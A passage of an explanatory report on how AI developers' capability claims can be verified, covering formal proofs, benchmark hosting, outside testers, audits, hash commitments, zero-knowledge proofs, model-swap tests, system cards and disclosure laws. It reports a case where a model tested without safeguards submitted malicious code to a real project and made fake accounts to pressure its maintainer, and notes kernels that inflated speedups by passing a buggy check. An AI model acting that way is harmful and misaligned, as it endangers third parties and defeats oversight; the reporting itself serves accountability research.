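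Developers can reduce the problem by requiring the formal proof to correspond to the written one. The formalization system *AIProver* (2026) requires each intermediate lemma of the written proof to appear in Lean with a matching statement, and requires the Lean proof to use the same method. The repository for *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) links each numbered statement and proof step to its Lean counterpart and lists the differences in form.

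### Who found it, and how

Checking a proof does not verify claims about how it was found. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), OpenAI said that 10,000 agents had found the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. Neither figure can be checked from the Lean code, which would be the same if ten agents had taken a year.

OpenAI announced the result on September 8. According to Computational Complexity (2026), Buckmaster had posted about related work with Alpöge hours earlier. The pair released three results checked in Lean and held back a fourth because its check hadn't finished. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that researchers from New York University and Anthropic accused OpenAI of taking advantage of leaked details of their research. Buckmaster had been using OpenAI's coding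 tool, so some of his prompts had passed through the company's servers. Live Science reported that OpenAI denied having seen the unpublished work and said Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

Comparing the proofs won't settle whether there was a leak. Buckmaster and Alpöge built on a research program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already made public, so another team could have arrived at a similar approach on its own. OpenAI's internal records would be better evidence.

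3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Most computer scientists believed that the time needed to solve it had to grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a faster algorithm. Programmers can run such an algorithm on examples, but they need a proof to know how its running time grows for all larger ones. Anthropic said in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. The date matters because OpenAI published its result on October 26, and a proof contains no evidence of when anyone found it.

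Different records would support each of these claims:

| Process claim | Useful records | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| It took 88 hours | Server logs of when each agent started and stopped | Earlier failed runs |
| 10,000 agents worked on it | Job records and computing bills | How many agents contributed anything |
| No human gave any input | Every prompt, file and message the model received | Who chose the problem, and hints in the training data |
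| The model found it on October 16 | A commitment published that day | Whether a person helped |
| The developer didn't use a rival's work | Dated training data, and logs of who viewed stored prompts | Tips passed on in conversation |

A commitment is a short code computed from a hidden document, like the hash that Sutherland posted with the Riemann proof. A developer can publish the commitment on the day of a discovery and the document later. Anyone can then confirm that the document existed on that date and hasn't changed. Server logs are weaker evidence if only the developer holds them, because the developer could leave some out. An outside auditor or a cloud provider could confirm that the logs are complete.

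In August 2026, Anthropic announced another result, a new lower bound connected with the zeros of the zeta function, and gave a fairly detailed account of it. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Sumner's other messages were mostly encouragement. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

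The account includes the failed first attempt and describes the human help, so it is more specific than claims of "no human input". But it is Anthropic's summary, not a log. At roughly four characters per token, the full output would be about 120 megabytes of text, small enough to post online. Developers have a good reason to withhold it, since competitors could train their own models on the reasoning, but they could let an auditor read it in confidence.

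The input may be enough to check a narrower claim about how much help a system had. According to *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026), Axiom's system received one file, which stated the three main theorems and contained no solutions. If readers accept that this was the only input, they know how much help the system had, but not how many times Axiom ran it.

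### Solutions that already existed

A proof can also be correct without being new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. Bloom replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted the post.

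Finding those papers was useful, since Bloom had missed them, but Weil's post described a literature search as a series of discoveries. Checking the proofs in Lean wouldn't have exposed the error, because the post was wrong about who found the proofs, not about whether they were correct. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which examines ten proofs that OpenAI released in August, therefore treats claims about a result's history as something people must check separately from its logic.

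The best evidence of novelty is a thorough search that finds nothing, followed by publication, so that experts can object. Before Anthropic announced its August result, Claude downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found it, and two Anthropic mathematicians examined the work. AI systems have since produced proofs of Erdős problems that really were open. Lean lists some from January 2026, each with a formal version.

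### The attack on HAWK

Outsiders can also test an attack on a cipher or signature scheme directly. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For example, a key that once took 2^128 steps to break would now take about 2^64, which is 18 billion billion times fewer.

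That can still be too many steps to run in practice, so cryptographers usually test an attack like this on shortened keys that they generate themselves. They check whether the work grows with key length as the theory predicts, then check the mathematics for full-size keys. They need the description of the attack but not access to the model. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so Anthropic could publish the details without putting users at risk, as publishing an unpatched browser flaw would.

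The attack convinced HAWK's designers, who had the most reason to look for a mistake in it, and they withdrew the scheme the next day. The attack is not evidence for Anthropic's figures of 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, which are claims about the process.

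## Outside testing of systems that stay closed

Anthropic published the attack on HAWK, so cryptographers could check it without using Claude. But checking what a closed model can do in general requires testing the model, and its developer decides who can test it. The developer can let a benchmark's owner run the test, give testers early access, open its records to auditors, or publish cryptographic evidence about something it keeps secret.

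### Hidden questions

In November 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation launched a program to certify scores on its ARC-AGI benchmarks. *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* explains that the foundation recognizes only scores from its own tests on hidden tasks.

*ARC Prize Verified*, the ARC Prize Foundation's current policy, describes the testing procedure. The foundation writes a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning level and token limits, then runs the test with code that anyone can read. It sends the hidden tasks to the model through the developer's interface, scores the answers and publishes the results. For ARC-AGI-3, it also publishes replays of the model's moves.

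The foundation requires developers not to keep these "semi-private" tasks, which is why it declined to test Claude Fable 5. It accepts that some tasks may still leak over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks, since a shrinking gap can mean that models have learned the hidden ones. This comparison is no longer useful when a model gets nearly everything right, because both scores are then close to 100%.

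The foundation runs each test only once, so readers can't see how much a score varies between runs. ARC-AGI-2 has only 120 semi-private tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000. All of Astra's listed runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost more, so the foundation presumably made an exception or counts the cost differently.

Five AI laboratories began sponsoring the foundation when it launched the program, so it now tests models from some of its donors. Its rules forbid sponsors from seeing hidden tasks or delaying results. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a laboratory must stay out of decisions about it. The foundation publishes results for a new model within 30 days of its release.

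A panel of three outside academics, originally four, reviews the policy but not individual results, so outsiders have to trust the foundation to follow its rules on each test. The open code and replays would make some kinds of favoritism hard to hide, but not a leak of the hidden tasks.

### Testers with early access

Some testers get access to a model before its release. They include Epoch AI; METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do; and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

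*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside testing of closed systems as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few, mainly the government institutes, had seen more, such as a model's written reasoning or the developer's internal documents. Confidential contracts usually set the terms, and developers could influence when the tests took place, what they covered and what the testers published.

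Time limits matter most when a test finds nothing. If testers still haven't gotten a model to break into a computer after three weeks, someone with more time or better prompts might succeed.

Outside testers differ in their funding and publication rights. METR doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, though it uses free access and computing credits. Epoch AI built FrontierMath with OpenAI's money, and the UK institute is publicly funded. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 because METR had seen confidential information.

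The UK institute's report of August 4, 2026 shows how much access outside testers can get. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and with live internet access. The institute's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm.

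Turning off the safeguards let the institute measure the model's own abilities, which testers of Fable 5 couldn't do while Anthropic's filters were blocking or redirecting prompts. But it also made the test more dangerous. A few days earlier, Anthropic had reported three other incidents, in which models without safeguards reached real computer systems because someone had misconfigured an outside evaluator's test environment.

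Readers often learn about outside tests only from the developer's summary, which can contain mistakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview included findings from Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator. Anthropic corrected these findings a day after publication to match the latest version of Eleos's report. Readers can catch such errors if they have the evaluator's own report.

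### Testers the developer hires

A developer can also pay a company to test its system, as Subquadratic did with Appen. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls it a serious conflict of interest when companies pay their own auditors. Hired testers don't always report favorable results, though, and Appen's results for SubQ were mixed.

Anthropic hired six security firms to check flaws that Claude had found in open-source software. By November 2, 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, according to Anthropic (2026). The confirmed findings include flaws that someone had already reported and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The 94.2% excludes another 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without this check.

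Hired reviewers agreed with Claude's severity ratings more often than maintainers did. In April, Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of them. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them critical or high, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

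These are different sets of flaws, so the gap doesn't prove that the contractors were too generous. Maintainers may also prefer to play down flaws in their own software, and Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. But a reader who had seen only the 89% would have trusted Claude's ratings too much.

### Audits with inside access

Brundage and colleagues argue that developers of the most capable models need full audits, in which independent experts see confidential information and publish their conclusions. Their proposal covers safety and security, but many of the same checks would work for capability claims.

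Publication alone can't earn trust. Some details should stay secret because they would help attackers get around safeguards or help competitors copy the product. Other details mean little to people without the right expertise. A company that reports on itself can also leave out bad results, and the public can't test systems that the company uses only internally.

Auditors would work at one of four levels of assurance. The costs are rough guesses.

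| Level | Duration | What auditors can use | What they could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with and without filters, and some private documents | Differences between the documents and actual practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Some model internals, training and test logs, and staff interviews | Long-running concealment and systems they didn't sample | $1 million or more |
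| 3 (high) | Several years | All models and training data, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and physical tests of chips | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, only the first level was practical. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples. They thought the second level could be ready by mid-2026, and the top two possibly in 2027 with enough investment.

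For capability claims, a second-level audit would add the most. Auditors would rerun a sample of the developer's tests, which could expose cherry-picked results. They would also check that the model they examined is the one customers get. Such an audit could have caught the switch between Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick before the launch, and might have explained why OpenAI reported a much higher score for o3 than Epoch did.

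An audit can be right about one system and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, auditors may examine the best-behaved model and miss a riskier internal one, or the developer may change a filter or add a tool after the audit.

The case against relying on publication is convincing for closed models, but audits require trust in the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors depending on a few large clients. They propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and, from the third level, payment from someone other than the company being audited. Brundage has an interest in the adoption of such audits because he leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes them.

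### Commitments to undisclosed flaws

A developer that can't reveal a result yet can publish a commitment to it, usually a hash, which is a short code computed from the file containing the result. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the word "hello" gives a code that starts with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that starts with 185f8db3. Anyone who has the file can compute its code, but the only known way to recover the file from its code is to guess. Finding a second file with the same code is also practically impossible, so nobody can swap in a different file later.

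Short secrets are easy to guess, however. If a developer published the hash of a benchmark score with one decimal place, a rival could hash all 1,001 possible scores and see which one matched. Adding a long random string before hashing prevents this.

Anthropic used commitments when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. More than 99% of the flaws it found were still unpatched, so the researchers couldn't publish the details without helping attackers. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

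Instead they published 15 hashes of reports and working attacks, and promised to replace each hash with the document itself within 135 days of reporting the flaw. The deadline was August 20 for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement. In July the post still showed only the hashes.

A commitment is weak evidence until the developer opens it. Carlini and colleagues warn in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Identical files have identical hashes, and the 15 hashes are all different, so at most one file is empty, but any of them could contain nonsense.

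Anthropic has also kept a public ledger of commitments since May, which held 7,349 hashes on November 2. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an entry once its disclosure window has closed and Anthropic has revealed it. The reader downloads the document, computes its hash and compares it with the one in the ledger. A match shows that Anthropic had the finding. The document also gives the exact version of the software and the steps that trigger the flaw, so a programmer can build that version and test whether the flaw is real.

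The dates in the ledger are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. A commitment proves only that a file existed by the time someone else could have saved a copy of the hash. Garrity found in September that Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, each time in a large batch.

A dishonest developer could also commit to many guesses and reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic makes this harder by never removing a hash, so failures stay visible. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 1,654 entries marked as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn, together 28% of the ledger. Some withdrawals are harmless, since an edited finding gets a new hash and a new entry.

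VulnCheck also found only 217 entries marked as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard reports 629 patched flaws. Part of the difference may come from fixed flaws that Anthropic hasn't revealed yet, but outsiders can't confirm this. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders also can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco have found and quietly patched in their own software.

The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'" (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Opened commitments partly address this complaint, but not his other objection, that Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws. Testing that objection requires running the other models on the same software.

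### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues apply this idea to test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer commits to the model's weights, runs the model on the test, and produces a proof that those weights gave those answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

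Checking can be much faster than repeating the calculation. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. The checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, r, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr.

This check needs only three multiplications of a table by a column, far less work than computing AB. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 independent checks is less than one in a million. The checker has to know A and B for this. Zero-knowledge proofs use similar random checks but replace the secret numbers with commitments to them.

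Producing the proof is the expensive part. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, GPQA's 448 questions would take about 112 hours, or roughly $220 at $2 per chip-hour. If the work grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would require about 77 times as much work, and long written reasoning would add more. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying model properties among the field's unsolved problems.

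A proof can also be valid even if the developer trained the model on the test questions or the grading program had a bug. *When verification brings no significant risks, refusal is a confession*, an essay in favor of verification, considers zero-knowledge proofs ready for small amounts of secret data that people already know to be authentic. Benchmark scores often aren't known to be authentic, because outsiders can't tell whether the test had problems like these.

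### Attested hardware

Some chips can provide similar evidence with much less computation. The chip runs a program in a protected area of memory, called an enclave, that the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip computes a hash of what it loaded and signs the hash with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. An outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed test program and the committed weights.

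The same setup can hide the tester's questions from the developer and the model's weights from the tester. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this on Nvidia H100 chips with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only with small systems that customers don't use.

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model queries. Setting up and checking the system also takes extra work.

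The main weakness is that the outsider has to trust the manufacturer and the chip. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could use an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from protected server processors. A dishonest developer that owns its computers has that access. This is one reason the highest audit level includes taking sample chips apart to look for tampering.

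### Testing for a swapped model

A proof about one model doesn't show that customers are getting that model. Proofs attached to individual answers could show this, and projectvail's *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* describes them as a way for users to confirm which model produced an output. Until such proofs are affordable, statistical tests are the practical option.

In *Model Equality Testing*, researchers compared hosted Llama models with trusted copies. A tester sends the same prompts several times to the service and to the copy, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. Next, the tester mixes the answers for each prompt, splits them at random into two new sets and measures the difference again, repeating this hundreds of times. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. With an average of 10 answers per prompt,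 the test typically caught an altered model 77% of the time.

A positive result shows a difference but not its cause, which could be a new system prompt, compression or another model. The test can also miss a small change, and a service that recognizes the test prompts could send only those to the right model.

Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, but second-level auditors could record a statistical signature of the model they examined and later compare it with the public service.

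### When verification misleads

In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris and colleagues object that cryptographic and statistical methods can make accountability worse. Researchers have to simplify a governance problem before a computer can check it. Paris and colleagues argue that these simplifications contain systematic errors, which dishonest developers can exploit while gaining undeserved trust from the proof.

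Several cases support the objection. Sakana's kernels passed an automatic check that had a bug, and a zero-knowledge proof of that check would have certified the inflated speedups. A proof of o3's FrontierMath score would not have shown how OpenAI used the questions it had. The hashes in Anthropic's ledger are sound, but readers have to take the company's word for the dates beside them, and a casual reader could easily trust both equally.

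Experience in finance suggests that people read too much into narrow assurances. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent gap between what auditors promise and the public's belief that an audit rules out fraud.

In other cases, though, the simplification does no harm, because the question is only whether two files are the same. If Meta had published a cryptographic commitment to the weights behind Llama 4 Maverick's rating, anyone could have hashed the released weights and seen that they were different. Without proof, a dishonest developer can lie about the narrow claim as well as the broad one.

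The objection is strongest when a proof replaces other scrutiny, for instance if a developer offers a proof of its test score to avoid an audit and a regulator accepts it. Stating exactly what a proof covers would help, but someone also needs the power to ask about what it leaves out. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* similarly argues that accountability for automated decisions requires the authority to intervene as well as access to evidence. A customer who proves that a service swapped its model still needs a contract or a regulator to get a refund.

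## How laboratories and independent developers document capabilities

Few closed models get a full outside audit, so the most detailed public account of how a model was tested usually comes from its developer. Laboratories publish this account as a system card, a model card or a safety report. Independent developers may publish only a README file (the text that introduces a code repository) or a forum post.

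### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), when most machine-learning models did one narrow job. They wanted developers to release a page or two with each model, covering its intended uses, its test data and its accuracy for different groups of people. One of their sample cards described a program that detects smiles in photographs and listed its error rates by age and sex, so a company considering the program could see where it was likely to fail.

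Developers now use system cards to justify releasing a model as well as to describe it. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight of them, starting with OpenAI's card for GPT-4, which relied heavily on examples of risk. Later cards rely more on thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. In its card for Claude 4, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for helping people make weapons such as biological ones, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards. That card has 124 pages, and Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200.

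Google DeepMind puts its full results in separate safety reports and summarizes them in its model cards. Samadi thinks a set of documents can be clearer than a single long one, but sees a risk that only the short model card will circulate.

A developer wants high scores in a model card's chapters on coding or mathematics, but a low score in the chapters on weapons and hacking lets it release the model with fewer safeguards. A reader therefore has to look for inflated scores in the first group of chapters and for scores that are too low in the second.

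### Low scores as evidence of safety

A model can score badly on a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't get the best out of it. Getting the best out of a model, with suitable tools, good prompts and several attempts, is called elicitation. Several results from 2025 and earlier show how much it matters:

- Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some AI research tasks, and 0.21 for the previous version. METR had already gotten 0.51 from that previous version. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable but did not explain why.
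- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation. On one set, the success rate rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests hadn't shown that.
- Google DeepMind first gave a model about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.

Critics also objected that the laboratories published results without explaining how those results supported their conclusions about safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three biology tests, and OpenAI thought a fourth was becoming too easy to be useful. It concluded that its models were not yet able to help novices create known biological threats, but were close. It didn't state what result would have changed that conclusion. Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons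 without making clear which tests it based this on.

Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added scores from human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three tests, and its scores on the others were plausibly within the margin of error of theirs. On one test, the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison favors Gemini.

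The companies may still have been right, since someone who can answer questions about laboratory procedures can't necessarily guide a novice through making a weapon. But a developer who relies on that distinction has to say so, and preferably test it.

### STREAM and other reporting standards

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting such tests after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. Some of its 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders. The first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, but most of the criteria would suit a coding test equally well.

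| Part of the report | What STREAM asks for |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The threat in question, the scores that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test and grading | The number and type of questions, the source of the grading criteria, and how well graders agree |
| Running the model | The exact version, the active safeguards and the elicitation methods |
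| Results | A mean or maximum, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | Human scores and how the testers recruited the people, or a reason for using another comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would prove it wrong, predictions for future models, the time available before release, and any disagreements |

Each STREAM criterion has a minimum version that earns partial credit and a fuller one that earns full credit. If a detail would help someone misuse a model, the developer can leave it out of the public report, give it to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. The score covers only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it completely.

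Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. Two analysts, working separately, usually graded each test, and the companies could comment before the grades became final. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, in part or in full, by at least one report, and the other seven by none. No report included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what would prove its conclusions wrong.

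Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could document capabilities much better just by copying one another. On a virology test that all three used, Google reported confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores but no confidence intervals.

The same virology test shows why question format matters. OpenAI had the models pick one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends asking for every correct answer. On that harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

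McCaslin and colleagues also describe related proposals. Audit Cards would record the evaluators' resources and who reviewed their work, and the Foundation Model Transparency Report would include prompting methods, code and outside findings.

### Two cards from September 2026

Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days later.

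| Item | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | For jailbreak tests, the model without its production safeguards | Final snapshots unless stated otherwise, with the configuration named in each section |
| Harness and settings | For repeated attacks, one unsafe answer in the allowed attempts counts as a failure | A section on the harnesses for teams of agents |
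| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts | Error bars on factual questions |
| Outside results | Gray Swan, on hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent | METR, on AI research ability |
| Later changes | Six dated entries in September | Dated changelogs in the earlier cards for Mythos Preview and Fable 5 |

(A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.)

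Anthropic's rule about versions is especially useful because Fable and Mythos have the same weights. Mythos tests measure what the model can do, while Fable tests measure what ordinary customers get. Anthropic also acknowledges that it ran most of the tests itself and generally took rivals' scores from their own publications or public leaderboards, so those scores may come from different harnesses.

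A developer may report the number of test items for one result but not for another in the same card. OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare how often Astra and its predecessor misbehaved, but Reuel and Hardy couldn't find the size of its hallucination test. Anthropic's Claude 4 card listed 33 questions for a private bioweapons test, so a single answer changed the score by 3 points.

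The change logs list corrections to errors that could mislead a reader. Anthropic removed a quotation from the Mythos Preview card because it came from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the Fable 5 card, it corrected the model name on figures in three sections. That card had also said that Fable did best on a business simulation at "max effort", which Anthropic changed to "high effort". This correction matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for the highest setting.

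OpenAI also logged larger revisions. It explained which alignment tests it had built after training the model and, to reduce confusion, removed a metric comparison plot from the section on how the model reasons about being graded or monitored. Readers of the current card can't see the plot, so they can't judge whether removing it was reasonable. Keeping every old version online would solve this.

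The reasoning in these documents has improved since 2025. Anthropic now explains its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model at the lower threshold could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, while a model at the higher threshold could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 between the two, with "some uncertainty". It also calls one test of online influence campaigns inconclusive, because the test used simulated people and seems to have become too easy.

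Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation and independent testing for both hacking and harmful manipulation. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for biological and hacking risks but did not publish the results. According to Samadi, Meta's later report on Muse Spark gives the risk before and after safeguards, with confidence intervals and a changelog.

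### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A few companies publish better cards, but by one measure the industry as a whole became less open in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models, from training data to effects on users. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models.

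Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford HAI notes that the researchers first revised the original indicators in 2025. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time that year. Adding these companies can't explain Meta's drop from 60 to 31, but tougher indicators may account for some of it.

A developer's customers seem to affect how much it discloses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four developers that sell mainly to businesses disclosed far more than the other nine, averaging about five times as many points on training data and other matters that come before a model's release. Business customers may ask harder questions before they buy. However, with only four such companies, IBM's very high score raises the average a lot.

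The index counts what companies disclose without testing it, so a high score doesn't show that a company's claims are true. It also covers much more than capability, so a developer could lose many points for not disclosing its energy use and still document its benchmark scores well.

### Late and missing cards

Even a good model card is of little use on launch day if it comes out weeks later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. On April 2, 2025, a spokesperson said a report on its newest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was "forthcoming", but a week later Google still hadn't published a card, Fortune (2025) reported. When it did, an AI governance expert called the card "meager", according to Fortune. The fuller report that Reed and colleagues examined came out on June 27.

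Developers also decide whether to publish a model card, what it covers and when to release it. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider it a frontier model (one of the most advanced available). Its card for GPT-5.4 did not cover the Pro version. Subquadratic released SubQ's card six weeks after launching the model.

Some developers report no evaluations on certain subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists more than ten chemical and biological evaluations from Anthropic for Claude 4 Opus and none from DeepSeek for R1, whose weights anyone could download.

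It isn't always clear when a developer should publish a model's card. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Its safety report is dated October, and the accompanying blog post appeared on October 13 (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). If developers don't have to publish a card until general release, early users can praise a model for weeks before anyone else can read about its tests.

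### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of this practice a legal requirement. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with stricter rules for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. They can include this information in a system card. Early access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment.

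SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has gone further with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

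The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which would satisfy STREAM's request for examples. The public gets at most a summary of the report. Anthropic has written one compliance framework that covers both California's law and the EU code.

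These laws mainly deal with safety. They cover capabilities that could be dangerous, such as hacking, but a company can obey all of them without giving evidence that its model is good at accounting. For example, Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, but none of these laws requires it to publish the designs or solutions.

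Ordinary advertising law applies to such statements. US companies must have a reasonable basis for factual claims in their advertising, but they normally don't have to publish that basis.

### Why disclosure laws can fail

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, identify three fallacies in training data disclosure laws. Lawmakers assume that the required information is enough for their purpose, that companies will provide it accurately, and that publishing it will change what companies do. Lawmakers could make the same mistakes in laws about tests.

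The information developers must disclose is often too general to show whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. Checking this requires at least a way to look up whether a given question is in the training data. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires such access. California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires only a high-level summary.

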